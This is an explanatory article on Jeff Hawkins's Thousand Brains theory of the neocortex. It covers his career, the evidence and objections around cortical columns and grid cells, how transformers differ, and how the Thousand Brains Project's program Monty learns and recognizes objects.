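# The Thousand Brains theory and Jeff Hawkins's case for neuroscience-based tests of AI

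## Jeff Hawkins, the cortical column and the terms used here

The Thousand Brains theory is an account of how the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, learns about the world. Jeff Hawkins, an American computer designer who turned to neuroscience, developed it with colleagues at his company Numenta. According to the theory, the neocortex consists of many similar units called cortical columns, and each column learns complete models of objects as a sensor, such as a fingertip or a small patch of the retina, moves over them. Columns sensing the same object then agree on what it is by a kind of vote. The theory's name refers to the many models of a single object, such as a coffee mug, that a brain holds across its columns. A small nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, is now building the theory into a program called Monty, and its members argue that such a program can learn in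 ways that today's mainstream AI cannot.

### From handheld computers to a theory of the brain

Hawkins earned a degree in electrical engineering at Cornell in 1979 and went to work for Intel. That autumn he read an issue of *Scientific American* about the brain, in which Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, complained that neuroscience lacked a broad framework of ideas. Hawkins decided to supply one, but Intel declined to fund a brain research group, and MIT rejected his application for graduate study in 1981. According to Hawkins and Blakeslee's *On Intelligence* (2004), MIT's AI researchers saw no need to study real brains in order to build intelligent machines. He later tried for a doctorate at Berkeley until the university turned down his proposal for a theory of the neocortex. So he went back to computers, founded Palm in 1992, designed the PalmPilot, and left in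 1998 to start a second handheld computer company, Handspring. He hoped that success in industry would pay for his brain research, and in August 2002 he opened his own research center, the Redwood Neuroscience Institute.

*On Intelligence*, which Hawkins wrote with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, set out what he called the memory-prediction framework. In this framework, the brain stores an enormous number of patterns it has met before. When new input arrives, it predicts what will come next by recalling what followed similar input in the past. It does this all the time, mostly without our noticing. Hawkins and Blakeslee called this ability "the crux of intelligence" and thought it a mistake to define intelligence by behavior instead. In a 2017 talk at MIT, *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, Hawkins gave a simple argument for the idea. If he ran his hand along the lectern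 and met a slight dip, he would notice it, and he could only notice it if he had expected something else. This seems to support the view that brains predict their input, but it doesn't show how they do it or how much of intelligence prediction explains.

Hawkins's record as a forecaster of AI is mixed. In 2004 he and Blakeslee asked why a person could tell a cat from a dog in a fraction of a second when a supercomputer could not do it at all, and they expected programmers to keep failing as long as they ignored the differences between computers and brains. Neural networks that are based very little on brain anatomy can now tell cats from dogs and hold conversations. He seems to have been much closer to right in thinking that it would be far easier to build machines that outdo people at physics and mathematics than to build the walking, talking robots of fiction.

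In 2005 Hawkins founded Numenta with Palm's former chief executive, Donna Dubinsky, and the researcher Dileep George. By 2017 it was a private laboratory of twelve people whose stated goal was to reverse-engineer the neocortex. The main addition to the 2004 framework in those years was location. A brain can predict what a moving finger will feel next only if it keeps track of where the finger is on the object. Hawkins presented the resulting theory to general readers in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), which Bill Gates reviewed that year.

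The Thousand Brains Project began inside Numenta. In the project's retrospective talk *2025/12* (2025), its director, Viviane Clay, traced the history of Monty back to 2021. Quach (2024), in *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*, reported a $2.7 million grant from the Gates Foundation and quoted Hawkins as saying that the foundation had approached Numenta. The foundation's grant record, *Thousand Brains Project* (2024), lists $2,690,496 over 24 months from May 2024. Its global health division gave the money for an AI platform with affordable uses in low- and middle-income countries. Numenta described the grant as partial funding in November 2024, when it launched the project publicly and opened up the code.

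In January 2025 Numenta announced that the Thousand Brains Project had become a separate nonprofit, with Clay as executive director and seven full-time employees. Hawkins became its research adviser and sits on the boards of both organizations. Numenta kept the business of making conventional neural networks run faster and promised not to enforce its relevant patents. In its own announcement, the project said its reasons for the split included freedom from "for-profit motivations" and protection from a buyer who might shelve the research.

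The Thousand Brains Project remains a small research effort. Clay's review of 2025, in the project's *2026/01* (2026), listed two papers and the first time Monty moved a sensor in the physical world. In *2026/04* (2026), she reported a working prototype of a link to MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and improvements in how Monty models objects made of other objects. Quach put the large technology companies' spending on computers at tens of billions of dollars as early as 2024. Any comparison between Monty and mainstream AI therefore also compares very unequal budgets, and one should not expect Monty to match the range of a commercial model.

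### The neocortex and Mountcastle's repeating unit

Only mammals have a neocortex. In humans it is a folded sheet about 2.5 millimeters thick that takes up about 70 percent of the brain's volume. Different regions of the sheet deal with sight, touch, hearing and language, yet they have similar kinds of cells, in similar layers, with similar connections. Hawkins acknowledged at MIT that the similarity is imperfect, but he considered it the most remarkable thing about the tissue.

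The idea that one unit repeats across the whole cortical sheet comes from Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how he arrived at it. In the 1950s Mountcastle recorded from single cells in the part of a cat's cortex that receives touch. When he lowered an electrode straight through the sheet, nearly all the cells along its path responded to the same kind of stimulation at the same place on the body, such as the bending of hairs on one patch of skin. When he inserted it at 45 degrees, the place on the body shifted gradually as the electrode advanced. Mountcastle concluded that the cells form vertical columns, at most half a millimeter wide. His co-workers doubted this enough to ask him to leave their names off the paper. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found columnar patterns in the visual cortex, during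 research that won them a Nobel Prize.

In a 1978 article, Mountcastle extended the idea to the entire neocortex. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", and nothing intrinsically sensory about the sensory cortex. A region is visual because its input comes from the eyes. In *On Intelligence*, Hawkins called the article the Rosetta stone of neuroscience, and its appeal to an engineer is clear. If every region has the same circuitry, then perhaps every region runs the same learning algorithm, and seeing, feeling and speaking differ only in the input that algorithm receives. Someone who worked out what a single column does would then understand most of how the neocortex works. They could also write one program, copy it many times, and connect the copies to any sensors.

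However, the inference from similar tissue to a single algorithm is Hawkins's own. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out that Mountcastle wrote only of a processing function that is "qualitatively similar" from region to region. Mountcastle was even more cautious in his later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), where he wrote that units within one large division of the cortex resemble each other, but units in different divisions may differ in their cells, their connections and even their "mode of neuronal processing".

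According to Haueis, most neuroscientists today would dispute that the cortex consists of uniform vertical columns. In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, Haueis and Margulies (2026) describe problems with the idea that seventy years of research have not resolved. Nobody has found an anatomical border between columns. Many areas do not respond in a columnar way. In the auditory cortex, for instance, the maps of sound features often occupy only some of the layers. Columns also vary between species and between individuals, with little sign that the differences matter. Rats lack the columns that group cells by edge orientation in a cat's visual cortex, but their cells are still highly selective for orientation. In some squirrel monkeys, the columns that separate input from the two eyes are present in only part of the primary visual cortex, yet the monkeys' vision is intact. Haueis and Margulies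 conclude that the column has persistently failed as a name for a universal building block. Another candidate for such a block is the "canonical microcircuit", a typical pattern of wiring between cell types that has no fixed edges.

The missing borders between columns probably don't weaken the Thousand Brains theory much. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) uses "column" for roughly a square millimeter of cortex and calls the word "a convenience of nomenclature". An earlier paper from the same group, *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning* (2017), also treats a repeating functional unit as a useful idea whether or not it has sharp edges. The doubt about a common computation is more serious. The theory needs one if it is to cover language and abstract thought as well as touch and vision, and the similarity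 of the tissue cannot establish that one exists. This doubt matters less for Monty, because a program can work well even if the brain does something else.

### A finger on a mug

Four of the theory's terms are easiest to learn from one example. Suppose someone explores a mug in the dark with one fingertip. The mug's reference frame is a coordinate system that is fixed to the mug and moves with it. Its origin could be the center of the base, with one axis pointing out towards the handle, a second at right angles to it, and a third pointing up through the opening. In centimeters, the point on the rim above the handle might be at (4, 0, 10).

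Now the finger slides three centimeters down the outside. Adding the movement to the old location gives the new one:

(4, 0, 10) + (0, 0, −3) = (4, 0, 7)

Path integration means keeping track of a location by adding up movements in this way. The route doesn't affect the result. If the finger first runs all the way around the rim and then slides down, the movements add up to the same total, so it ends at (4, 0, 7) again.

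At that location the finger meets the top of the handle. The learner stores "start of a handle" at (4, 0, 7), alongside "smooth rounded edge" at (4, 0, 10), and after a number of touches it has a model of the mug. This is sensorimotor learning, which means learning from both what the sensor feels and how it moved. The movement matters because the same touches without their locations could have come from many other objects. The learner can then use the model to predict that there should be a handle three centimeters down from this point on the rim. If the finger finds a bare wall there, it is on a different object or was not where the learner assumed.

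Pose means position and orientation. Both the mug and the small patch of its surface under the fingertip have a pose. If the mug is tipped onto its side, the handle is still at (4, 0, 7) in the mug's own frame, but the hand now has to move sideways through the room to get from the rim to the handle. The learner must therefore convert each hand movement into the mug's frame before adding it. To do that, it has to work out the mug's orientation as well as what the object is. Hawkins and colleagues propose that each column does these calculations with cells like the grid cells that track an animal's location in a room.

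### Transformers, forgetting and benchmarks

Most of today's leading AI systems are built on the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A transformer first cuts its input into pieces, which are tokens (words or fragments of words) in a language model and square patches of an image in a vision transformer. It turns each piece into a list of numbers and revises these lists over many layers. The central operation, attention, scores how relevant each piece is to every other piece and mixes their information in proportion to the scores. In "the mug fell and it broke", attention can add information from "mug" to the numbers for "it". The network uses the final lists to compute its answer, such as a probability for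 each possible next token or for each possible name of an object in a photograph.

The weights start out random. During training, a program gives the network examples from a large, fixed dataset, measures the error of each answer, and works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

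Training repeats this adjustment a great many times in large models, and developers usually leave the weights unchanged afterward. Language models are trained at this stage to predict the next token, so prediction alone does not distinguish Hawkins's account of the brain from a transformer, but movement and location do.

The update rule also explains a well-known weakness called catastrophic forgetting. Every weight contributes to many abilities. If a network learns to recognize mugs and then trains only on staplers, each step reduces the error on staplers, but nothing in the formula preserves the ability to recognize mugs, so performance on mugs may collapse. The opposite ability, learning new things in sequence while keeping the old, is called continual learning. One common remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which requires storing the old examples and training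 on them again. A finished transformer can still use new information in its input without any change to its weights, but only while that information remains in the input.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare systems on equal terms. A benchmark for object recognition might use a hundred objects, in orientations that no system saw in training, and score each system by the share it names correctly. A benchmark can only measure what its designers chose to include, and researchers can fairly easily design one that favors their own system. Hawkins has his own views about what a test of intelligence should measure.

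The project's case rests on a contrast between two ways of learning. Its members describe mainstream AI as passive because a network receives data that people collected, in an order it does not control. The network then spreads what it learns over one shared set of weights. A sensorimotor learner decides where to move next and stores each observation with its location on an object. The project's members therefore expect Monty to need fewer examples, to keep old knowledge while it gains new, and to recognize a familiar object in an unfamiliar pose. These predictions need testing. The two ways of learning also overlap, because developers sometimes train transformers by letting them act and scoring the results. Where Monty does perform better, the cause could be movement, but it could also be that Monty receives better information about three-dimensional shape or keeps its model of each object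 separate from the others.

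## How a cortical column is thought to learn an object

The mug example assumed that a patch of cortex can track where a fingertip is on an object and predict what the fingertip will feel there. In four papers between 2016 and 2019, Hawkins and his colleagues at Numenta tried to explain how neurons could do this. They began with the single neuron and later worked out where the location information might come from.

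### Neurons that predict their input

A neuron in most artificial networks multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The pyramidal cell, the most common excitatory neuron in the neocortex, is more complicated. It has thousands of synapses, the contact points where it receives signals from other neurons, and most of them sit far out on its branches, the dendrites. A single distant synapse has almost no effect on the cell body. But if 8 to 20 synapses close together on one branch become active at the same moment, the branch produces its own spike. This raises the voltage of the cell body for a while, though usually not enough to make the cell fire.

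Physiologists had already observed this rise in voltage. Hawkins and Ahmad (2016), in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses, a Theory of Sequence Memory*, proposed that it is a prediction, meaning only that the cell is ready to fire early. The cell's main input arrives at synapses near the cell body. If that input comes while the voltage is raised, the cell fires slightly sooner than its neighbors, and fast inhibition then keeps the neighbors quiet. A correctly predicted input therefore activates only a few cells, while an unexpected one activates many.

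It may seem odd that ten or twenty synapses could recognize a pattern of activity among a huge number of cells. They can if only a small share of the cells is active at any time. Suppose that 2,000 out of 200,000 cells are active, or 1 percent, and that a branch has synapses with 10 of those 2,000 and produces a spike only when all 10 are active. In an unrelated pattern, each of the 10 cells has about a 1 in 100 chance of being active, so the chance of a false match is about

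0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

The scheme depends on sparse activity, because if half of all cells were active at once, the same branch would give a false match about once in a thousand patterns. A branch can also have 20 synapses with cells in the pattern but need only 10 of them, so it recognizes the pattern even when half of those cells are missing. False matches remain extremely rare. Hawkins and Ahmad estimated that a cell with 6,000 synapses, at 20 per pattern, could recognize about 300 patterns.

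In the model, a cell learns by growing new synapses on one stretch of dendrite. Each possible synapse has a "permanence" between 0 and 1, which rises when the synapse would have helped to predict the cell's activity. The synapse counts as connected once its permanence passes a threshold. The cell can store a new pattern on an unused stretch, so learning it need not disturb the old ones. An ordinary neural network stores its patterns in shared weights, which is one reason to expect the model to forget less.

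Hawkins and Ahmad used these neurons to build a memory for sequences. They arranged the cells in mini-columns, thin vertical strands much smaller than a cortical column, and gave all the cells in a mini-column the same main input. Suppose the network has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY. The letter C activates the same mini-columns in both, but a different cell in each mini-column fires depending on whether the sequence began with A or X. The network can therefore predict D after ABC and Y after XBC.

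They tested a network of 2,048 mini-columns with 32 cells each on a stream that mixed repeated sequences with random elements, so at most half of it was predictable. The network reached this 50 percent limit after about 2,500 elements. A version with one cell per mini-column, which could not use earlier context, reached only about 33 percent. When they changed the sequences, accuracy fell and then recovered, and switching off up to 40 percent of the cells barely affected accuracy.

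The test used artificial data designed to show off these properties, and the model ignores the timing of a sequence. *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* (2022) reports that the model's learning rules correspond only partly to known biological mechanisms, and describes a more realistic version that still learns sequences with context. Dendritic spikes are well established, but the idea that they act as predictions is still a hypothesis.

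### From sequences to objects

The next note in a melody depends on the notes before it, but what a finger feels next on a mug depends on where the finger moves. In the model of a cortical column that Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui proposed in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning* (2017), the distant synapses therefore receive the sensor's location on the object instead of the previous input. A feature such as a rounded edge still activates its own set of mini-columns, but the location now determines which cell fires in each of them, so the active cells represent a rounded edge at one particular place.

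The proposed column also has an output layer, whose active cells represent the whole object. While the column learns a mug, the same output cells stay active as the finger moves, and they form connections with the cells for each feature and location in turn. The column's model of the mug consists of these output cells and the feature-location pairs they connect to. This lets a column that senses only a fingertip-sized area at a time store a model of a much larger object.

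The researchers inferred that a location signal must exist because the brain can predict what a moving finger will feel, but they had not seen the signal in any recording. Each finger touches a different place, so each patch needs its own location. In their simulations, they supplied the location to the network. They could not yet explain how a column would compute it, but they knew of cells elsewhere in the brain that do something very similar.

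### How grid cells could encode a location

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus that is older in evolution than the neocortex. As a rat walks around a room, each grid cell fires at many places that form a regular triangular lattice. The cells' firing tracks the rat's location even in the dark, so it must depend on information about the rat's movement. Grid cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation form a module. One module's activity repeats across the room, so it can't identify the rat's location by itself, but the combined activity of several modules with different lattices can.

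A one-dimensional example shows why. Take three modules whose activity repeats every 3, 4 and 5 centimeters, with one cell per centimeter, and let a finger start at a point where all three are at position 0. After the finger has moved 7 centimeters, the modules are at the remainders of 7 divided by 3, 4 and 5:

(0, 0, 0) → (1, 3, 2)

The first module is also at position 1 after 1, 4 and 10 centimeters, so it cannot identify the location by itself. But the combination (1, 3, 2) does not repeat until the finger has moved another 60 centimeters, because 60 is the smallest number divisible by 3, 4 and 5. Twelve cells can therefore distinguish 60 locations. A fourth module that repeats every 7 centimeters would raise this to 420 locations with 19 cells.

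Real modules work in two dimensions. Lewis, Purdy and colleagues (2019), in *Locations in the Neocortex*, give the example of 10 modules with 25 positions each, which yield 25¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴, combinations. In their model, a movement updates each module by the rule

new phase = (old phase + M × movement) mod 1

The phase is the position within the module's repeating tile, as a fraction of the tile's width and height. M is a matrix that scales and rotates the movement to fit the module's spacing and orientation. "Mod 1" keeps only the fractional part, so activity that leaves the tile at one edge re-enters at the opposite edge. Each module performs this update, called path integration, separately.

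The same cells can represent locations on many objects. When the column senses a new object, each module starts at a random position. If the mug in the example started at (0, 0, 0), a stapler might start at (2, 1, 4), and a 7-centimeter movement along the stapler would lead to (0, 0, 1). The rule for adding movements is the same for both objects, so the column has to learn it only once. The combinations on the stapler don't occur anywhere on a mug of ordinary size, so a location code also identifies the object. With only 60 combinations, a few more objects would soon lead to shared codes, but with 10¹⁴, two objects are very unlikely to share a code by chance.

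### One cycle, from movement to recognition

Lewis and colleagues assign the location to layer 6a, the upper part of the deepest of the neocortex's six layers, and the sensed feature to layer 4, in the middle. Hawkins and colleagues had already placed the object in layers 2 and 3, nearer the surface. Suppose a column has learned a mug and a drinking glass that have the same kind of rim, and the finger touches a smooth rounded edge. Nothing has predicted this feature, so all the cells in its mini-columns fire. They activate every location in layer 6a where the column has met such an edge before, all the way around both rims, and the output layer holds both the mug and the glass. The finger then slides three centimeters down, and the cycle begins:

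1. **Movement.** A copy of the motor command reaches layer 6a, where each module shifts all of its candidate locations by the same movement.
2. **Prediction.** The new locations prime cells in layer 4 for the features stored there. The candidate that began on the mug's rim above the handle primes the cells for the start of a handle. All the other candidates prime cells for a smooth wall.
3. **Sensation.** The finger meets the handle. The primed handle cells fire early and keep their neighbors quiet, while the cells primed for a wall get no input and do nothing.
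4. **Narrowing.** The active cells in layer 4 now activate only one location in layer 6a, at the top of the mug's handle. The glass drops out of the output layer.

If the finger had met a smooth wall instead, both objects would have remained possible and the column would have needed another movement. If the finger had met a feature that the column hadn't predicted for any candidate, all the cells for that feature would have fired, and the column would have started again with every place where it had met the feature before as a possibility. Roboticists use much the same strategy to find a robot's position on a map. They keep a set of possible positions, shift them all as the robot moves, and discard those that don't fit what it senses.

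The complete cycle combines two models that researchers simulated separately. The 2017 network had an output layer but was given its locations rather than computing them. Lewis and colleagues' network computed locations but had no output layer, and they read the object's identity from the location code.

### What the simulations found

In the 2017 simulations by Hawkins and colleagues, a column had 2,400 input cells and 4,096 output cells. Each object had 10 features drawn from a library of between 5 and 30, so many objects shared features. In one example, a single column needed 11 sensations to recognize an object, while three connected columns needed four. With enough columns, one sensation was sufficient. A single column recognized every object until it had learned about 400, after which its accuracy fell. Adding columns raised this limit slightly, and enlarging the layers raised it more.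 Scrambling up to 20 percent of the feature input, or 40 percent of the location input, did not reduce accuracy after 30 sensations.

Lewis and colleagues made each object by placing 10 features at random on a four-by-four grid. The network visited every point of an object once during training, then had to recognize the object from a different order of touches. They compared the network with an ideal observer, a program that checks each new touch against all the stored objects, and with a program that lists an object's features but ignores their locations. With 100 objects made from only 10 different features, a network with modules of 40 × 40 cells recognized objects almost as quickly as the ideal observer. With modules of 30 × 30 cells it was slower but always succeeded eventually, and with modules of 27 × 27 it often failed. The program without locations often could not identify the object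 at all, because many objects had the same features in different arrangements. This shows how useful location can be, although the researchers had designed the objects so that it would be needed.

The network stops recognizing objects reliably long before it uses up its 10¹⁴ codes. A common feature activates every location where the column has sensed it. If there are too many such locations, most of the cells in each module become active, and the activity is consistent with almost any location. The number of objects a network can recognize grows in proportion to the number of cells per module and the number of different features. Adding modules also raises it, but each additional module helps less. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the network reliably recognizes an object if at least one of its features is rare enough. With 10 modules of 10 × 10 cells, that feature could occur at up to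 about ten locations across everything the column had learned.

These results show that the circuit could work, but not that the brain uses it. The networks received clean, ready-made features, and Lewis and colleagues said that their tests were not a general benchmark for object recognition. Their objects were flat and always appeared in the orientation the network had learned. The network also received each movement in the object's own reference frame, so it skipped the difficult step of working out how the object was turned. *Orientation Invariant Sensorimotor Object Recognition Using Cortical Grid Cells* (Roux and van den Heever, 2022) later added cells that represent orientation, so that a similar network could recognize rotated objects.

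Another problem is that nobody has shown that grid cells can hold several candidate locations at once and move them all together, as each module must while the object is still ambiguous. In the continuous attractor network, a leading model of how grid cells work, several separate bumps of activity collapse into one. Lewis and colleagues leave open whether grid cells can do this and suggest that the cells might switch rapidly between the candidates instead.

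### What anatomy supports

The researchers chose the layers mainly by looking for cells with the right connections. The table separates the connections anatomists have found from the roles the theory gives them.

| Layer | Established connections | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Input from layer 4, long horizontal connections, output to other regions | The object, which stays the same as the sensor moves |
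| 4 | Sensory input by way of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and two-way connections with layer 6a | A feature at a location |
| 5 (its largest pyramidal cells) | Output to movement centers below the cortex, with a branch to the thalamus | Movements, and how the parts of an object are arranged |
| 6a | Two-way connections with layer 4 and input from motor regions | The sensor's location on the object |

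The link between layers 4 and 6a is probably the best argument for the scheme. About 45 percent of the synapses on layer 4 cells come from layer 6a, while less than 10 percent come from sensory input. Signals from layer 6a excite layer 4 only weakly, as expected if they prime cells without making them fire. But many kinds of context could prime a cell, so the wiring alone cannot show that the signals from layer 6a represent location.

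Some physiological findings also fit the theory. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to the same edge differently depending on where it lies on a larger figure, as the theory predicts for layer 4. Other findings fit less well. Hawkins and colleagues considered whether layers 6a and 5 might form a second copy of the recognition circuit, with layer 6a as its input. In that case layer 6a should fire first, but they noted that layer 5 cells often fire at the same time as layer 6 cells or slightly earlier, and they left the question open.

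The theory also requires movement to play a role throughout the neocortex, including in regions that look purely sensory. In their 2019 framework, Hawkins and colleagues point to the large cells in layer 5, which send signals to the brain's movement centers. In the visual cortex, for example, these cells project to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that controls eye movements. They write that such cells exist in all cortical regions "as far as we know". This is the proponents' own reading of the anatomy, and a connection to a movement center does not show what the signal represents. Guillery and Sherman, two anatomists who study the thalamus, think that these cells send out a motor command and that a branch to the thalamus passes a copy of it to the next region. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the cells alternate between representing movements and representing how objects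 fit together. This idea has much less support than the connections themselves.

### The search for grid cells in the neocortex

In 2017 Hawkins and colleagues wrote that they had no direct evidence of anything like grid cells in cortical columns. The most relevant recordings since then come from rats. In *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation*, Long and Zhang (2021) recorded 2,025 cells in the part of the neocortex that receives touch, while eight rats searched an arena for food. They classed 390 of the cells as spatially tuned, including 195 place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in one part of the arena. Nearly 10 percent of the recorded cells passed the test for place cells, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. The researchers also reported grid cells and cells that respond to head direction. When they moved a visual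 landmark by 90 degrees, the preferred places of the four cells shown in the paper moved with it.

This is striking for a touch area, but the cells followed the location of the rat's body in a room, while the theory predicts cells that follow the location of a paw or a whisker on an object. Finding those would require recording from an animal while it explores familiar objects by touch.

It is also unclear how widely other researchers accept the finding. Three years later, the review *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* (2024) still stated that nobody had recorded grid cells outside the entorhinal cortex in rodents. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) discusses grid cells in the sensory cortex, but Long and Zhang co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation. It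 also describes its account of what the cells might do as speculative.

Lewis and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice ran along a virtual track. Most of the recorded cells in the primary visual cortex encoded the animal's location on the track, even where the same scene appeared at more than one point. Lewis and colleagues treat the track as the object and the eye as the sensor. The errors in the cells' location estimates matched errors in the hippocampus, which Lewis and colleagues take as a sign that both areas use the same movement signals. But the visual cortex might instead receive the location from the hippocampal region, in which case its columns would not need their own grid cells.

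Most of the human evidence is indirect. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, which reflects the combined activity of many neurons. Because a grid cell's lattice has sixfold symmetry, researchers look for a signal that rises and falls with every 60 degrees of change in the direction of movement. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* (2025) reports such a signal in the right posterior parietal cortex and several other neocortical regions while people planned how to move a shield in a learning task. These regions are far from the first stages of touch and vision, so the result supports the idea that the neocortex uses grid-like codes for thinking more than the claim that every column has such a code. *Entorhinal grid-like codes for visual space during memory formation* (2025) describes an active debate over how far such MRI signals reflect the activity of individual cells.

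Work from 2026 has made the theory more testable without settling it. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (Goria, 2026) extends it to moving objects and makes a new prediction: if some cells are tuned to velocity in an object's own reference frame, their tuning should rotate when the animal recognizes the object in a different orientation. Goria describes the link to particular groups of neurons as a hypothesis. The older papers also contain tests that don't depend on this extension. According to Lewis and colleagues, for instance, blocking the signals from layer 6 should make activity in layer 4 denser, because the cells there would lose their predictions.

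### Objections and replies

Some neuroscientists doubt that columns have a function. Haueis recounts that Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams, who study the visual system, marked fifty years of Mountcastle's discovery with a 2005 review, having come to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". They based this partly on the variation between species mentioned earlier. Purves and colleagues went further and argued that columnar patterns arise "as an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation" (quoted in *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids*). Others still defend the column. *Columnar connectome* (2019) cites a large literature, mostly on the visual cortex of monkeys, in support of functional units less than a millimeter wide.

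Hawkins and colleagues reply that each patch of cortex only has to model its own part of the sensory input and sense different parts of the world as the sensor moves. It could do this whether or not it is visible as a stripe under the microscope. But then the familiar evidence for columns, such as Hubel and Wiesel's, does little to support the theory.

A related objection is that cortical regions differ too much to share one function. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) finds repeating modules in a wide range of mammals, including the platypus, which has them in the area that handles touch and electrical signals from its bill. But the modules are most common in primary sensory areas and less common in the regions that matter most for abstract thought. Regions also respond to different things. In the more conventional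 account, described in *Brain-AI convergence* (2026), the first visual region detects local edges and higher regions extract more abstract features, such as faces. Artificial networks that learn features in layers reproduce much of this pattern.

Hawkins and colleagues think the same circuit could produce these differences if it received different input. Higher visual regions get input from larger areas of the retina, so they would learn larger objects. Some regions would use locations on an object, and others would use locations relative to the body, which would help in reaching for things. They also argue that a column represents an object by the joint activity of many cells, so a cell recorded on its own would look like a detector for a simple feature. If so, much of the existing data cannot distinguish between the two accounts, but recordings from many cells at once, made while an animal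 freely explores familiar objects, could. The theory predicts that even in primary sensory regions, a stable set of cells in layers 2 and 3 will stay active for as long as the animal explores the same object.

Vision poses another difficulty, because each visual column receives input from one small patch of the retina and so would seem to have to learn every object for itself. *Potential Conflict in Thousand Brains Theory*, a post on the Thousand Brains Project's forum, describes an experiment that would expose the problem. A person stares at a fixed point while an unfamiliar logo flashes briefly in the upper left of the visual field. Later the same logo flashes on the opposite side, where it reaches columns that have never received it. The post assumes that the person would recognize the logo at once, but it reports no results.

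Normal eye movements would reduce the problem, because they move an object's image across many patches of the retina while a person is learning the object, but they can't help with a brief flash. Agreement between columns can't help either, because the columns that receive the second flash have no model of the logo. One forum member replied with a recording in which Hawkins suggests that the hierarchy of regions could solve the problem, perhaps with the hippocampus at the top memorizing new things instantly. This is compatible with the 2019 framework, in which not every column can learn every object. A higher region with input from both sides of the visual field could have learned the logo from the first flash. But then recognition would happen high in the hierarchy, much as in the conventional account, and the models in the lower columns would contribute little.

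The theory also relies on parts of the brain outside the neocortex other than the hippocampus. To learn that a mug has a logo, a column has to switch its attention between the two, and Hawkins and colleagues think this involves signals to the thalamus in a way they call poorly understood. Layer 5 sends movement commands to older structures that carry them out. People and animals also have drives and inborn fears, which are hard to explain if the neocortex is a uniform tissue that learns everything from experience, so these may well come from elsewhere in the brain. This is compatible with a theory of the neocortex, but it weakens the hope that understanding one column would mean understanding most of intelligence, because object models do not determine what is worth attending to or what to do about it. Engineers who build a system out of columns have to add ways to decide these things, beginning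 with a rule for where the sensor should move next.

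## How Monty stores and recognizes an object

Monty carries out the column's cycle of movement, prediction and narrowing with ordinary geometry instead of neurons. A location on a mug is a set of three coordinates, and a rotation is a matrix. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm and reports the first measurements of how well it works. The results show whether the strategy can recognize realistic objects, but they have no bearing on whether cortical columns contain grid cells, because Monty is not meant to imitate the brain at the level of cells. Monty has to identify an object and work out its orientation at the same time, a problem that Numenta's earlier simulations avoided.

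### Parts and messages

A Monty system consists of sensor modules, learning modules and a motor system. A sensor module converts raw input, such as a camera image, into a short message. A learning module, which stands in for a cortical column, stores models of objects and uses the messages to infer which object the sensor is on. The motor system moves the sensor. All of these parts exchange messages in a single format, the Cortical Messaging Protocol:

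message = (location x, orientation S, features n)

The location and orientation make up the pose of one small patch of surface, in a coordinate system used throughout Monty. The features are whatever else the sensor module measures there, such as color and curvature.

In Leadholm and colleagues' tests, the sensor was a simulated camera that recorded depth and color. It zoomed in on a patch of the object and produced a 64-by-64-pixel image, which the sensor module reduced to a description of the point at the center. To get the orientation, the module finds the surface normal (the direction pointing straight out of the surface) and the directions in which the surface bends most and least. For example, the outside of a mug bends most around the mug and least from top to bottom.

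The learning module therefore receives only a few numbers at each step, not a picture. The message format is not specific to cameras, so a touch sensor could in principle send data to the same learning module. Leadholm and colleagues left combining different senses for later work.

### Learning with the answers supplied

Monty's model of an object is a list of points:

model = {(x₁, S₁, n₁), (x₂, S₂, n₂), …}

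Each entry records a location on the object and the surface orientation and features at that location. The locations and orientations are in the object's own reference frame.

During training, the researchers give Monty the object's name and its rotation R. At each step, the learning module subtracts the previous location from the current one to get the movement v:

v = x(now) − x(before)

It then undoes the object's rotation and adds the result to its location on the object:

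new location on object = old location on object + R⁻¹v

R⁻¹, the inverse of R, is the rotation that would turn the object back to its original orientation. The module also applies R⁻¹ to the sensed orientation and immediately saves the new entry. On a new object, it can start from any location, since only the distances and directions between points matter.

Monty adds one entry to an object's model and leaves its models of all other objects unchanged, because it has no shared weights to adjust, unlike a neural network in training. Leadholm and colleagues call this the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning, in which connections form between neurons that are active together.

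In most of the experiments, Monty observes each object in 14 rotations, which correspond to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. For each rotation, the sensor scans the visible side in a spiral. Monty receives the true rotation every time, so it can combine all 14 sets of observations in one reference frame. To keep the models small, it skips points that closely resemble those already stored.

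Monty relies heavily on being given the object's correct rotation for each view. If one rotation were wrong, Monty would store a mug's handle in the wrong place. A child who picks up a new toy isn't given this information. Monty can also learn without labels. It first tries to recognize the object and its pose, then adds what it senses to the model, or starts a new model if every hypothesis has negative evidence. Leadholm and colleagues did not test this mode, so their accuracy figures are for a system that was given correct labels and rotations while learning.

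### A set of hypotheses from the first patch

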